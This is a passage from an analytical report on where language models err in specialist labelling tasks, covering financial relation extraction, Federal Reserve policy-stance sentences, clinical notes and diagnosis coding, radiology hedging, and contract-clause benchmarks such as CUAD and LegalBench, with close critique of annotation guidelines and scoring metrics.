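The last column follows from the label counts that Kaur and colleagues published. Their test set contains only 297 pairs of organisations with a relation, so at least 616 of the 913 pairs in the JPMorgan study had none. An annotator who marked every pair as "no relation" without reading the sentences would have scored higher than GPT-4 on dates, money and pairs of organisations. Such an annotator would be useless, but the comparison shows that GPT-4 lost points on pairs that had no relation.

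### Relations that are not there

GPT-4 often named a relation where the experts had seen none. It did so for 70.2% of these items with the full instructions and for 66.2% to 72.5% with the other prompts. PaLM 2 did the same for 74% to 81% of these items and MPT Instruct for 46% to 65%.

The JPMorgan team calls these answers "hallucinations", which it defines as inventing relations outside the list of options or replying off topic. The count seems broader than the definition, because GPT-4's accuracy and F1 are consistent with each other if the count includes every pair labelled "no/other relation" to which the model gave any relation, even one from the list. Some of these answers may have been true, since the label also covers pairs with a real relation that the list leaves out, such as supplier and customer.

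By the same label counts, at least 1,303 of the 3,598 items had no relation. GPT-4 wrongly assigned a relation to 70.2% of these, or at least 915 items, which accounts for about 72% of all its errors. It correctly labelled at least 84% of the items that did have a relation.

This weakness matters more in practice than in the test because relations are sparse in real filings. The location of a company's headquarters, for example, may appear only once. Almost all randomly chosen sentences would have been labelled "no relation", so Kaur and colleagues kept sentences with phrases that signal a relation, such as "net revenue" and "served as". This reduced the share of "no relation" to 45.5%.

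Suppose instead that somebody runs a model over 10,000 pairs and 90% of them are unrelated. A false-alarm rate of 70% on the 9,000 unrelated pairs yields 6,300 false relations. Even if the model labels all 1,000 true relations correctly, only 1,000 of the 7,300 relations in the database are real, so precision is at most about 14%. In general,

precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s)),

where s is the share of pairs that are truly related, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. With REFinD's own mix of pairs, the same model could reach a precision of 63%. To reach 80% when nine pairs in ten are unrelated, it would need a false-alarm rate below 3%.

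The 14% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary text. REFinD's unrelated pairs include many near misses, because each sentence had to contain a phrase that suggests a relationship. A model should more easily reject two names that merely appear in the same sentence. But the false-alarm rate would have to be much lower before the output could be used without checking.

The prompt can change how readily a model answers "no relation". When labelling relations between organisations and dates, GPT-4 was 74% accurate with the full instructions. Its accuracy fell to about 48% when the prompt included one worked example with reasoning, and rose to 83% with five. The single example paired a company with the year it was formed, while the five included two pairs with no relation. The single example may have led GPT-4 to favour the kind of answer it showed.

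One of the worked examples was also wrong. LecTec was organised in 1977 and went public in December 1986, but the prompts without reasoning give December 1986 as its formation date. The crowdworkers made the same mistake with Mississippi Power. The bad example probably did limited harm, since the prompt containing only that example scored 66%, compared with 48% for the correct version with reasoning.

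Newer work found a similar excess of false alarms on a different financial task. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and asked models to find the faulty sentences and name the type of error. Some errors required reasoning across the document, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicts a table. GPT-4o found 57% of these, but only 28% of its reports were right. Human checkers found fewer, 44%, but 85% of their reports were right.

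Reasoning first helped the open model Qwen3-14B avoid false alarms more than it helped it find errors. On the same type of error, its precision rose from 16% to 41%, while its recall rose only from 17% to 23%. GPT-4o's recall may be inflated, because He and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and screen the errors before five experts checked them.

### Neighbouring labels and conspicuous ones

When a relation did exist, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 often confused labels with similar meanings, such as "member of" and "employee of", or "formed in" and "operations in". In one example from the JPMorgan team, W. Howard Keenan Jr. had been a director of the company Midstream Management since 2014. Both models chose "member of" instead of the experts' label, "employee of".

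The models were right by the published rules. Kaur and colleagues use almost the same case to illustrate the opposite error, in which John Doe sits on a company's board and a model wrongly labels him an employee when he is only a member. The JPMorgan paper gives two more examples of board members whom the experts labelled as employees and the models labelled as members.

Models also chose the most conspicuous relation in a sentence when the annotators chose another. One sentence describes Orbital Tracking buying contracts under an asset purchase agreement among four companies, and mentions in passing which of them own which. The experts and crowdworkers chose "subsidiary of" for the marked pair, but the models chose "agreement with". The sentence is mainly about the agreement, and a parent and its subsidiary can both be parties to it, so both labels are arguably true and the annotator has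 to pick the better one.

A sentence about Hawaii Gas is less clear. It said that Hawaii Gas had signed licensing agreements with two firms, both indirect subsidiaries of Macquarie Group, and the task was to label how Hawaii Gas is related to Macquarie. The models again chose "agreement with", which is wrong because the agreements were with the subsidiaries. The experts chose "subsidiary of", but the sentence says this about the other two firms, not Hawaii Gas, so "no relation" looks better than either answer.

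The paper prints nine sentences that models labeled differently from the experts, and the experts' label is clearly right only for the Orbital Tracking sentence. The team picked these sentences as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often the reference labels are wrong. But they make it risky to treat GPT-4's 64.6% as a measure of how well it understood filings.

Incomplete instructions can also cause errors. Kaur and colleagues reworded several REFinD labels after annotators had confused them. "Member of" became "(board, committee) member of", and "operations in" gained the note "headquartered elsewhere". The guideline that Tseng and colleagues gave their models leaves out both additions. The models had no way to learn the rule about board members, so the prompt caused some of their errors.

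Labelled examples can give a model some of the information that a guideline leaves out. In *GPT-FinRE*, Rajpoot (2023) gave OpenAI models the training examples most relevant to each new sentence and reached an F1 of 71.8% on REFinD, placing third in a competition. GPT-4 with plain instructions scored only a few points lower, and part of that gap could come from differences in the test items.

### Hawkish, dovish or neutral

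The Federal Reserve sentences are easier to understand, but labelling them depends more on convention. The dataset is named after the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. *Trillion Dollar Words* (Shah, Paturi and Chava, 2023) collected sentences from the committee's minutes and press conferences and from officials' speeches between 1996 and 2022, and two annotators independently labelled about 2,400 of them. A "dovish" sentence points to looser policy, such as lower interest rates, and a "hawkish" one to tighter policy. "Neutral" covers mixed signals, no change, and anything not directly related to the policy stance.

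Ordinary sentiment is a poor guide to these labels. Rising employment is good news and rising inflation is bad, but both are hawkish because they give the Fed a reason to raise rates. Officials also tend to soften any clear statement, so Shah and colleagues split some sentences at words such as "but" and "while" to let each half have its own label.

The annotation guide lists what counts as dovish or hawkish on each of eight topics. Many of its rules depend on choosing one of several possible economic interpretations. A rising dollar counts as dovish, presumably because it makes imports cheaper and so lowers inflation. But high interest rates also tend to push the dollar up, so a model could reasonably take a rising dollar as a sign of tight policy and label it hawkish, which would be wrong under the guide.

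The reasoning behind other entries in the guide is harder to reconstruct. The guide treats "price stability" as dovish when it appears with "maximum employment" and hawkish when it appears with "sustained growth". Hawks are usually defined, including in *Interpreting Fedspeak with Confidence* (2025), as people who give more weight to price stability. The Fed's two main objectives are price stability and maximum employment, so a routine restatement of them contains the dovish pair. Under money supply, the guide lists an increase in M2 as dovish and a high money supply as hawkish, although M2 is a standard measure of the money supply.

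The labels can look odd without the guide. *Op-Fed* (2025), a paper on labelling transcripts of the Fed's meetings, reproduces two examples. One sentence is labelled hawkish for reporting that yields on inflation-indexed government bonds had risen more sharply than those on ordinary bonds, which fits the guide's rule that rising Treasury yields are hawkish. The other is labelled dovish, even though it describes an easing downturn, with smaller falls in employment and industrial production than earlier in 2009.

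*Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stranger example, in which an official remarks that the basic problem in tackling the inflation of the 1970s is having one observation and many competing theories. The reference label is hawkish. The small open model Qwen3-8B answered "neutral" with each of eight prompts, including one meant for this task, and answered "hawkish" only with a blend of the prompts that the researchers had selected using validation data. "Neutral" seems a fair reading of a remark about economic history, so the better score may come more from matching the annotators' habits than from understanding the sentence better.

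Researchers often leave the labeling guide out of the prompt. Shah and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023 with a prompt that explained each label in a few words, and it reached an F1 of 0.59. *LabelFusion-TS* (2026) reused that prompt word for word to label 13,017 more sentences automatically. It reports that 99.98% of the replies were in a readable format, but a readable reply can still break a rule about the dollar that the model never saw.

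Including the guide may not help much either. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues supplied all eight topics, and their best result on these sentences was 70.4%, from GPT-4o with self-consistency. Liu and colleagues gave two low-cost models only a short criterion for each label, and those models scored 66% and 73%. This is weak evidence because the models and samples differ.

Labeling conventions differ between central banks. *Reading Copom's Tone* (2026) covers the committee that sets interest rates in Brazil. Its prompt has a fourth label for material outside monetary policy and instructs the model to label a sentence neutral if it only reports the rate decision. A bare announcement of a rate rise therefore gets the same label as a balanced remark about the economy. The prompt also counts worsening public finances as hawkish and describes three past dates as reference points, such as March 2020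 for "strongly dovish". A model that scored well on the Fed's sentences would still have to learn these rules.

### Other financial labels in 2026

Liu and colleagues also tested their two models, Jev and GPT-6 Luna, on other kinds of financial text, giving both the same short criteria and no examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Labels | Test items | Jev | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
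| Environmental, social or governance topic | 4 | 1,000 | 94 | 94 |
| Sentiment in analysts' reports | 3 | 1,000 | 79 | 81 |
| Forward-looking statements in annual reports | 3 | 1,000 | 80 | 78 |
| Sentiment in news headlines | 3 | 343 | 77 | 65 |
| Evidence of fraud in filings | 2 | 51 | 65 | 65 |
| Severity of Chinese risk warnings | 4 | 1,000 | 39 | 40 |

The models do well when the labels name distinct subjects but badly when the labels are points on a scale. The risk warnings are the extreme case, because the four degrees of severity have no natural boundaries and a short criterion gives little guidance on where to draw them. The fraud score is too imprecise to interpret, because it is based on 51 filings and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

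The models also confuse neighbouring labels on forward-looking statements, as they did with the board members. Annotators sort each sentence into specific statements about the future, non-specific ones, and statements that aren't about the future. The models handled the specific ones relatively well, but Jev found 65% of the non-specific ones and GPT-6 Luna 53%. An analyst using the models to separate a company's concrete forecasts from its vague optimism would miss much of the vague optimism because it would get one of the other two labels.

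## Where do models go wrong on clinical notes and biomedical abstracts?

A sentence from a company filing usually contains the relation the annotator has to name. But in a hospital note, the fact that determines the label may be on another page, or the doctor may have left it out because any colleague would know it. AP-Relation, the dataset that the atrial fibrillation example comes from, has both problems.

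### The assessment and the plan

A daily progress note usually records symptoms and recent events, then measurements such as blood tests, scans and vital signs, then the assessment and the plan. *Hierarchical Annotation for Building A Suite of Clinical Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2022) uses progress notes from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. Two medical students labelled how each entry in the plan relates to the assessment, producing 5,934 labels from 768 notes. The team discarded another 741 notes, about half of those it reviewed, because their plans listed organ systems such as "renal" without naming a problem. A model used in a hospital would have to process notes like these too.

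Two physicians wrote the guideline, which defines four labels:

- Direct: the entry deals with the main diagnosis or problem, or with one related to the main symptoms in the assessment.
- Indirect: the entry deals with a complication of the main problem, with another diagnosis listed anywhere in the note, or with a new problem in the same organ system.
- Neither: the entry names a diagnosis or symptom that meets none of these criteria.
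- Not relevant: the entry names no diagnosis or symptom.

Suppose an (invented) assessment reads "58-year-old man with cirrhosis, vomiting blood on arrival, none since." The plan might contain these entries:

| Plan entry | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal varices: banded yesterday, continue octreotide | direct | the source of the blood |
| Acute kidney injury: creatinine 2.1, give fluids | indirect | a complication of losing blood |
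| Glaucoma: continue eye drops | neither | no link to the main problem |
| Physical therapy to see him tomorrow | not relevant | no diagnosis or symptom |

The first two labels depend on knowledge that the note leaves out. Cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, obstructs blood flow through the liver, so pressure builds up in the veins of the gullet and makes them swell. These swollen veins are the varices, and one of them has burst. The entry never mentions blood, so a reader who doesn't know what varices are can't tell that it deals with the main problem. For the kidney entry, a reader also needs to know that heavy blood loss can deprive the kidneys of blood.

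An entry on the cirrhosis itself would be harder to label. It counts as direct because the cirrhosis made him vomit blood, so it is a problem related to the main symptom. It also counts as indirect because the cirrhosis is a listed diagnosis other than the main one. The annotator has to decide whether the man is in hospital for his liver or for the bleeding, and the guideline has no rule for cases where both labels fit.

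"Neither" is the right label for the glaucoma entry only if the rest of the note never mentions glaucoma. If glaucoma appears in the list of past illnesses, the entry is "indirect" under the guideline, although the man's eyes have nothing to do with his bleeding. By the same rule, the atrial fibrillation entry from earlier is "indirect" if the patient's history lists the condition. The two students disagreed most often over whether an entry was "indirect" or "neither".

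The students could look up the patient's history, but Tseng and colleagues gave their models only the assessment and one plan entry, along with a guideline. Three of the guideline's eight criteria refer to the rest of the note, so the models had too little information to determine some of the labels, however much medicine they knew.

### Scores on the clinical notes

*Progress Note Understanding* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition on the same data. Eight teams trained language models, far smaller than today's, on 4,670 labelled pairs and tested them on 677 others. The best team reached a macro F1 of 0.82. The teams' best systems averaged an F1 of 0.92 for "not relevant", 0.81 for "direct", 0.80 for "neither" and 0.67 for "indirect". The low score for "indirect" makes sense because the label combines three rather different situations and borders on both "direct"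 and "neither". Like the later models, all the systems were at a disadvantage because they labelled pairs without reading the rest of the note.

Gao and colleagues print one case that every system mislabelled. A 60-year-old man with high blood pressure came to hospital with food stuck in his gullet after eating roast beef at a baseball game. The plan entry concerns a shadow on his chest X-ray, which the doctors suspect is aspiration pneumonitis, an inflammation caused by breathing something in. The reference label is "indirect". Gao and colleagues explain the link by saying that his high blood pressure may worsen his outlook. A simpler explanation is that a man with a blocked gullet can easily inhale food or saliva, so the inflammation is a complication of the main problem. If the dataset's creators can give such a roundabout reason for a label, a model could reach the right label by different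 reasoning from the annotators, or miss it for a defensible reason.

In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested large language models on 73 of these pairs without giving them any training examples, and accuracy ranged from 54.8% to 71.2%. Answering "neither" every time would score about 32% on the full dataset, so the models clearly interpreted a good deal of the notes correctly.

Discussion between the models sometimes lowered these scores, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because the notes contain too many specialised medical terms. The missing patient history may matter at least as much. If none of the three models has that history, discussion can't supply it, and a persuasive guess from one model may be adopted by the others.

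### Parts of a research abstract

This problem does not arise with CODA-19, the set of coronavirus abstracts in those tests, because the model is given the whole text. The annotator labels each short segment as background, purpose, method, finding or contribution, or other. Software can then extract, for example, only the findings from thousands of papers.

The guideline defines each label by the questions that a segment answers, and some of these questions are similar. "High-level research questions" belong to the background, while a "specific hypothesis" belongs to the purpose, so the annotator has to judge how specific a question is. A segment can also have only one label, even if it fits two. In the hypothetical segment "To test whether masks reduce infection, we followed 900 nurses," the first half is purpose and the second is method.

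The end of an abstract can also be hard to label. Many abstracts close with a sentence such as "These results may guide future vaccine research." Under a literal reading of the guideline, this is background, because one of the questions that define background is how the work might help other researchers. Most readers would label it as findings or contribution. The "other" label also covers segments that the annotator is unsure about, and nobody can predict an annotator's doubts from the text alone.

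Models have nevertheless improved most on these abstracts. In the 2025 tests by Tseng and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the older Claude 3 Opus by 21 points here, its largest lead on any of the five datasets. Part of the gain comes from Claude 3 Opus's low score, which was more than ten points below GPT-4o's. Still, a gain this large suggests that blurred borders cause fewer errors when the passage contains everything the annotator used.

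### Follow-up instructions in discharge notes

In *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which are among the newest models tested on clinical labels of this kind. They used CLIP, a set of discharge notes in which experts marked everything that somebody still has to do after the patient goes home. If a model misses an item, nobody might order a blood test the patient needs.

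The models first decided whether each sentence called for any action, then assigned those that did to one or more of seven categories, such as appointments and medication. The researchers revised the prompts repeatedly on training data, taking more care than Tseng and colleagues, who used uniform prompts.

Of the 15,591 test sentences, 1,771 (about 11%) contained an action. GPT-5.2 found 78.5% of these, and 84.4% of the sentences it picked did contain an action. It missed about 380 sentences across 100 discharge notes, or nearly four per patient. Older software trained on CLIP did better at finding the sentences with actions, with an F1 of 86.6% against 81.3% for GPT-5.2. Dalmia and colleagues report both scores but write that GPT-5.2 outperforms the older software at this step. They base this on comparing GPT-5.2's average over two classes (89.5%) with what is evidently the older software's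 average over the seven categories (66.8%).

The second step went worse. The table shows F1 in per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model.

| Category | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 81.2 | 76.5 | 74.7 |
| Instructions to the patient | 77.1 | 75.0 | 67.7 |
| Laboratory tests | 73.3 | 75.4 | 69.7 |
| Imaging | 52.5 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| Procedures | 49.1 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
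| Medication | 40.5 | 42.7 | 55.9 |
| Other helpful context | 25.0 | 18.2 | 13.5 |

The results for medication follow-up are worrying. GPT-5.2 found only 39% of the sentences that the experts had given this label, while the older Claude model found 67%. The models missed some of these sentences because they describe past events and only imply a future task. For example, one sentence reports that doctors had started the patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, and gives the target range for clotting. The models often discarded it, but a doctor would know that someone has to keep testing the patient's blood.

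Models can also lose points for skipping sentences about past events. In one note, the experts gave the medication label to a sentence about antibiotics that the hospital had already stopped or continued during the stay, even though the sentence gives no instruction for after the stay. A similar sentence about aspirin in the same note has no label.

Other errors come from a labeling rule based on layout. CLIP automatically labels every sentence in the "discharge instructions" section as a patient instruction, so a line telling the patient to stop taking Lasix, a diuretic, often has only that label. The models also added the medication label, which seems right, but this counted as a false positive.

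Some errors arose because the researchers gave the models 15 sentences at a time. When the heading "Discharge Medications" fell into one batch and the list of drugs into the next, the models received the drug names without the heading and did not recognise them as a medication plan.

Dalmia and colleagues conclude that the scores probably understate how well the models understand the notes. They give examples that support this but do not count how often each kind of error occurs. The labels can't be mostly noise, because the older software trained on them reached an F1 of 66.8% on medication, so it must have learned a pattern that the prompts did not convey. Whatever its cause, the shortfall matters to anyone who needs those particular labels. For someone who needs a safe list of tasks, the warfarin sentences matter far more than the Lasix ones.

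### Diagnosis codes

Diagnosis coding is the clinical labelling task with the longest list of labels. Hospitals and insurers use the International Classification of Diseases, whose American version (ICD-10-CM) has about 72,000 billable codes. The coder reads a note and chooses up to 12 of them.

Models do much worse at this than at other clinical work. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages. The table gives the best score, out of 100, that any model reached without worked examples in the prompt.

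| Kind of task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 |
| Classifying a text | gpt-oss-120B | 70.9 |
| Finding and labelling terms such as symptoms | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4 |
| Finding events with details such as time or severity | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.8 |
| Assigning standard codes | DeepSeek-R1 | 9.9 |

Different kinds of task are scored with different measures, so only large gaps between their scores mean much. Scores fall as the model has to decide more, such as where a passage starts and ends, which details belong to it, and which of thousands of codes fits. Including five worked examples in the prompt raised the average score of 91 of the 95 models, but scores for assigning codes stayed at around 15. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only 11 models, and only slightly.

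Wu and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam but 44.2 overall on their tasks. The 44.2 averages labelling with writing tasks such as summaries, so the contrast is less stark than it looks.

Some low coding scores reflect unfair tests. Researchers long relied on intensive-care records in which the codes cover the whole hospital stay but the notes cover only part of it, so a code may have no support in the text the model reads. Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* by building a test from 120 outpatient notes that contain the evidence for their codes. Two experts coded each note, and the team settled disagreements by arbitration.

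Even the 2024 models scored low. With a one-line prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 43.0%, the open model Llama 3.1 405B 35.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B 12.3%. A specialised coding system trained on hospital stays scored only 24.8% on these shorter notes.

Many of the wrong codes were near misses. The codes form a tree, in which I11.0 stands for hypertensive heart disease with heart failure and I11.9 for the same disease without it. These codes differ by one digit but describe patients in quite different condition. When Yuan and colleagues rescored the answers so that a code counted if it matched the reference up to two levels further up the tree, Claude's F1 rose from 43.0% to 53.8%. They call near misses a substantial part of the failures, but by this measure near misses explain only about 11 of the 57 points Claude lost. The rest came from codes in the wrong part of the tree, codes the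 model missed, and codes it should not have assigned at all.

Over-coding is an easy mistake because the rules for when to assign a code are not medical knowledge. Under American rules, coders do not code a condition that an outpatient doctor merely suspects, and code the symptoms instead. Once the doctor has confirmed a diagnosis, coders leave out the symptoms that normally come with it. So "cough and fever, possible pneumonia" gets codes for cough and fever, while "cough and fever due to pneumonia" gets only the code for pneumonia. For a hospital stay the first rule is reversed, and coders treat a diagnosis that is still "probable" at discharge as confirmed. A model that codes every condition it recognises will assign outpatients billing codes for diseases they may not have.

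Past conditions raise a similar problem. To screen out old illnesses that a note only mentions in passing, coders use a checklist that asks whether the doctor monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated the condition at this visit. Yuan and colleagues added this checklist to a longer prompt. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 39.8% to 47.9% with detailed instructions alone, and to 55.6% with chain of thought as well.

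This is one of the few clear gains from written reasoning on specialist labels, and the size of the label list may explain it. A model can compare four labels all at once, but with 72,000 it has to work out what the patient has before it can look for the code. The same combined prompt lowered the score of Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, from 41.6% to 27.2%.

### Negation and doubt in medical reports

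A radiology report often names a disease to say that the patient doesn't have it. Automatic labellers used to search for keywords, so they got such reports wrong. *PromptRad* (2026) shows NegBio, a rule-based program, labelling a liver report as positive for cirrhosis although the report states that there was no evidence of it. NegBio also mishandled "R/O", the abbreviation for "rule out". Language models trained on such reports can learn to handle both.

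Models have more trouble telling uncertain findings from definite ones. Radiologists express uncertainty with phrases such as "cannot exclude" or "may represent". In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o labelled German-language reports on upper-limb X-rays. The researchers standardised the hedging terms and put examples in the prompt, but the model found only some of the uncertain cases that people had marked by hand. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) trained models on expert labels and found that uncertain observations were the hardest kind to learn, with an F1 of 0.61 when there was little training data.

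A hedged finding is easy to mislabel as either present or absent. If the model labels "possible fracture" as a fracture, a study of fractures includes people who have none. If it labels the phrase as no fracture, the study loses some of its hardest cases, and software trained on those labels learns from an unrealistically clear-cut set of X-rays.

Models also score lower when the task requires more detail. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries*, Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2025) labelled harmful events in the hospital records of elderly patients and trained several models, all smaller than the chat models. The best F1 was 0.943 for identifying broad types of event in a whole document, but about 0.675 for marking individual mentions with fine-grained labels. Rare events and complicated attributes caused the most trouble. Both tasks used the same documents, so a score for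 one is a poor guide to the other.

High scores on single findings can also overstate how reliably a labeller fills in a whole form. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), two language models read the same reports and labelled each of nine findings with one of three states, which distinguish definite findings from hedged ones. The models agreed on each single finding in 91.5% to 99.8% of reports, but on all nine in only 74.8%. If two labellers agreed on each finding 97% of the time, independently of the other findings, they would agree on all nine in about 76% of reports (0.97⁹).

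The 74.8% agreement rate is inflated by the many reports that give the models nothing to disagree about. Among the 914 reports with at least one affirmed or hedged finding, the two models gave identical answers for 53.7%. These figures don't measure accuracy, because two models can agree on a wrong label. But when the models differ, at least one is wrong, so at least one made a mistake in 46.3% of those 914 reports.

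## Where do models go wrong on contract clauses and court decisions?

In tests by Tseng and colleagues, models scored highest on contract clauses and lowest on court decisions. The way the researchers set up the tasks explains a good part of both scores.

### Three tests built on the same contracts

CUAD contains 510 contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator. They run from a few pages to over a hundred and cover 25 kinds of agreement, including franchise, licence and sponsorship agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues had law students search each contract for 41 types of clause, from those that state plain facts, such as the governing law, to those that could cost a buyer money, such as unlimited liability.

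After a first reading, the students ran keyword searches for clauses they had missed, then went through lists of the labelled clauses, one type at a time, and marked any that looked wrong. Experienced lawyers reviewed these lists with them. Finally, the team ran a contract-review program over the contracts, added the correct clauses it suggested, and repeated this until nearly all its suggestions were wrong. This produced 13,101 labelled clauses.

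Researchers have built three quite different tests from these labels. In the hardest, the model has to search a whole contract for a clause. It receives a question, such as whether a party needs consent to assign the contract to somebody else, and must copy out the relevant sentences or reply that there are none.

In the second test, the model labels each clause yes or no for a given type. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks, tests 38 of the clause types this way. For each type, it mixes clauses of that type with an equal number drawn at random from the other types. The random clauses are usually easy to rule out, since a clause about audits, for example, is very different from a ban on competing.

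In the third test, built by Tseng and colleagues, the model was given one clause and had to choose among 32 types. Always answering "yes" scores 50% on the yes/no test, while guessing at random among 32 types scores about 3%, so scores on the two tests are not directly comparable.

A high score on the yes/no test is also weak evidence that a model can find clauses. Suppose a model answers 95% of yes/no questions correctly, whether the right answer is yes or no. On the balanced test, 95% of its "yes" answers would be right. But only about 0.25% of a real contract is relevant to any one clause type, so only about one "yes" in 22 would be right there. False alarms would be a similar problem with rare relations in company filings.

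Real scores show a similar mismatch. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on finding clauses in 102 of the contracts. The table compares four of its results with the same models' averages over the whole LegalBench collection, taken from Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard that tests new models on the collection.

| Model | Finding clauses (F1) | LegalBench (accuracy, %) |
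|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.64 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.64 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.52 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 84.3 |

The order is almost exactly reversed. LegalBench covers much more than contracts, so some difference is expected, but a law firm that chose a contract-review model by its LegalBench score would have picked the worst of these four. Results on the test with 32 types also differ from LegalBench's. OpenAI's o3-mini beat GPT-4o on both of the legal datasets that Tseng and colleagues used in 2025, but it scores 71.5% on the leaderboard, at least eight points below GPT-4o.

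### How models fail to find clauses

The F1 scores from Liu and colleagues need careful reading because the study counted an answer as right if the copied text covered the whole labelled passage, however much else it included. About 30% of the questions had an answer in the contract, so a program that copied out the entire contract every time would have perfect recall and 30% precision. Its F1 would be 0.46, compared with 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

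The paper also reports F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. A program that always copies everything would score about 0.68 on it, level with the best model. Another measure in the paper, the overlap between the copied text and the reference, would expose such a program. It divides the number of words the two share by the number that appear in either.

GPT-4.1's F1 and F2 scores correspond to a precision of about 60% and a recall of about 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to about 38% and 71%. Given the share of questions with no answer, Gemini must have copied out text for nearly half of those questions, and GPT-4.1 for about a fifth. GPT-4 made the same kind of error on company filings, reporting relations that were not there.

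When a related clause did exist, the models rarely answered "no related clause". GPT-4.1 failed on about 31% of these questions but gave that answer on only 7%, while Gemini failed on about 30% and gave it on about 1%. Most failures were therefore incomplete quotations or the wrong passage. A false "no related clause" is worse for a lawyer than half a clause, which at least shows where to look.

The strict rule about covering the whole passage also casts doubt on one of the study's conclusions. Liu and colleagues found that the "thinking" mode of the open Qwen3 models mostly lowered F1, and they suggest that reasoning overcomplicates a simple task. For Qwen3 4B, F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.08, but the average overlap with the reference fell only from 0.34 to 0.30. For Qwen3 14B, F1 fell from 0.47 to 0.39 while the overlap rose slightly. The models evidently still recognised the clauses and found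 much the same passages, but quoted them less fully, which is a real fault if the lawyer needs every word.

Scores also vary widely between clause types. GPT-4.1 mini reached an F1 of about 0.9 on the governing law and the names of the parties, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. A company that misses the notice requirement may have to keep an unwanted contract for another two years, so an average over 41 types is not very reassuring.

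Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the models perform about as well as junior legal assistants. Their prompt told the models to act as junior legal assistants, but no real assistant took the test, so the comparison is only an impression. An assistant working alone would not score 100% either, since CUAD's trained students needed keyword searches, a second review and a computer program to catch what they had missed. Running GPT-4.1 on all 102 contracts cost about $50, the price of six minutes of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour.

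### Clauses that fit more than one type

In the test with 32 clause types, models don't have to search for the clause, and every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80% or more. Many of the remaining errors may come from clauses that fit two types. The guideline that Tseng and colleagues gave their models defines exclusivity as a commitment to deal only with the other party, including a ban on selling to or working with others. It defines a non-compete clause as a limit on competing with the other party or on operating in some region or line of business. The invented clause "During the term, Distributor shall not sell any other manufacturer's pumps in Canada" fits both definitions, because it commits the distributor to one manufacturer and keeps it out of part of the Canadian pump business.

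Anti-assignment and change-of-control clauses overlap in the same way. An anti-assignment clause requires consent or notice before a party transfers the contract, and a change-of-control clause requires it when a party merges, or sells its shares or nearly all its assets. One sentence can contain both: "Neither party may assign this Agreement without consent, and a merger counts as an assignment."

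Licence clauses are even harder to label because one sentence can fit several categories. For example, "Corvo grants Halden and its affiliates a perpetual, non-transferable licence to use the software" matches the definitions of a licence grant, a perpetual licence, a non-transferable licence and a licence to affiliates. The sentence is unambiguous, and a lawyer would want to know all four things.

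A clause in CUAD may have more than one valid type. The annotators worked from a separate question for each type, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe identifying the most relevant clauses for one type at a time, so one sentence could answer several questions. Tseng and colleagues told the models to select only the most appropriate label. If a fifth of the clauses had two valid types and a model chose between them at random, it would lose ten percentage points on valid answers. The best model scored 87%, so overlap on that scale would account for most of its lost points. The real share of such clauses is unknown, but researchers could avoid the problem by accepting any label that CUAD gives the clause.

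Overlap between clause types can also cause errors when a model is searching for clauses. "Liability is limited to the fees paid, except for breach of confidentiality" caps liability but leaves one kind uncapped, so it counts as both capped and uncapped liability under the CUAD definitions. A model searching for uncapped liability has to recognise an exception to a cap as the answer. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 mini did so badly on uncapped liability.

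The model's instructions were also much shorter than the annotators' hundred pages of rules, with only a sentence or a short paragraph for each clause type. Some of the omissions change what a label means. In CUAD, a clause that lets a supplier terminate the contract if somebody buys the distributor counts as change of control, but the guideline in the prompt mentions only consent and notice, so a model that follows it closely could reject the right label. The free page for The Atticus Project's *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) (Commercial Contracts) Labeling Handbook* (2021) lists the clause types, but the full guidelines are a paid download.

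CUAD's labels are also inconsistent. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tests, left CUAD out, partly because every model scored very low on it and partly because the labels seemed to need re-examining. For example, some labels for the parties contain only a company's name, while others contain a whole phrase defining how the contract refers to it. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues' models usually found the parties but copied text that matched the reference poorly. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) found that some labels omit surrounding text that a reader would need to answer the question.

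### What a paragraph of a judgment does

The court-decision task, FoDS, is one of the 162 in LegalBench. The model reads a single paragraph from a judgment and chooses one of seven functions:

- facts: the events that led to the lawsuit
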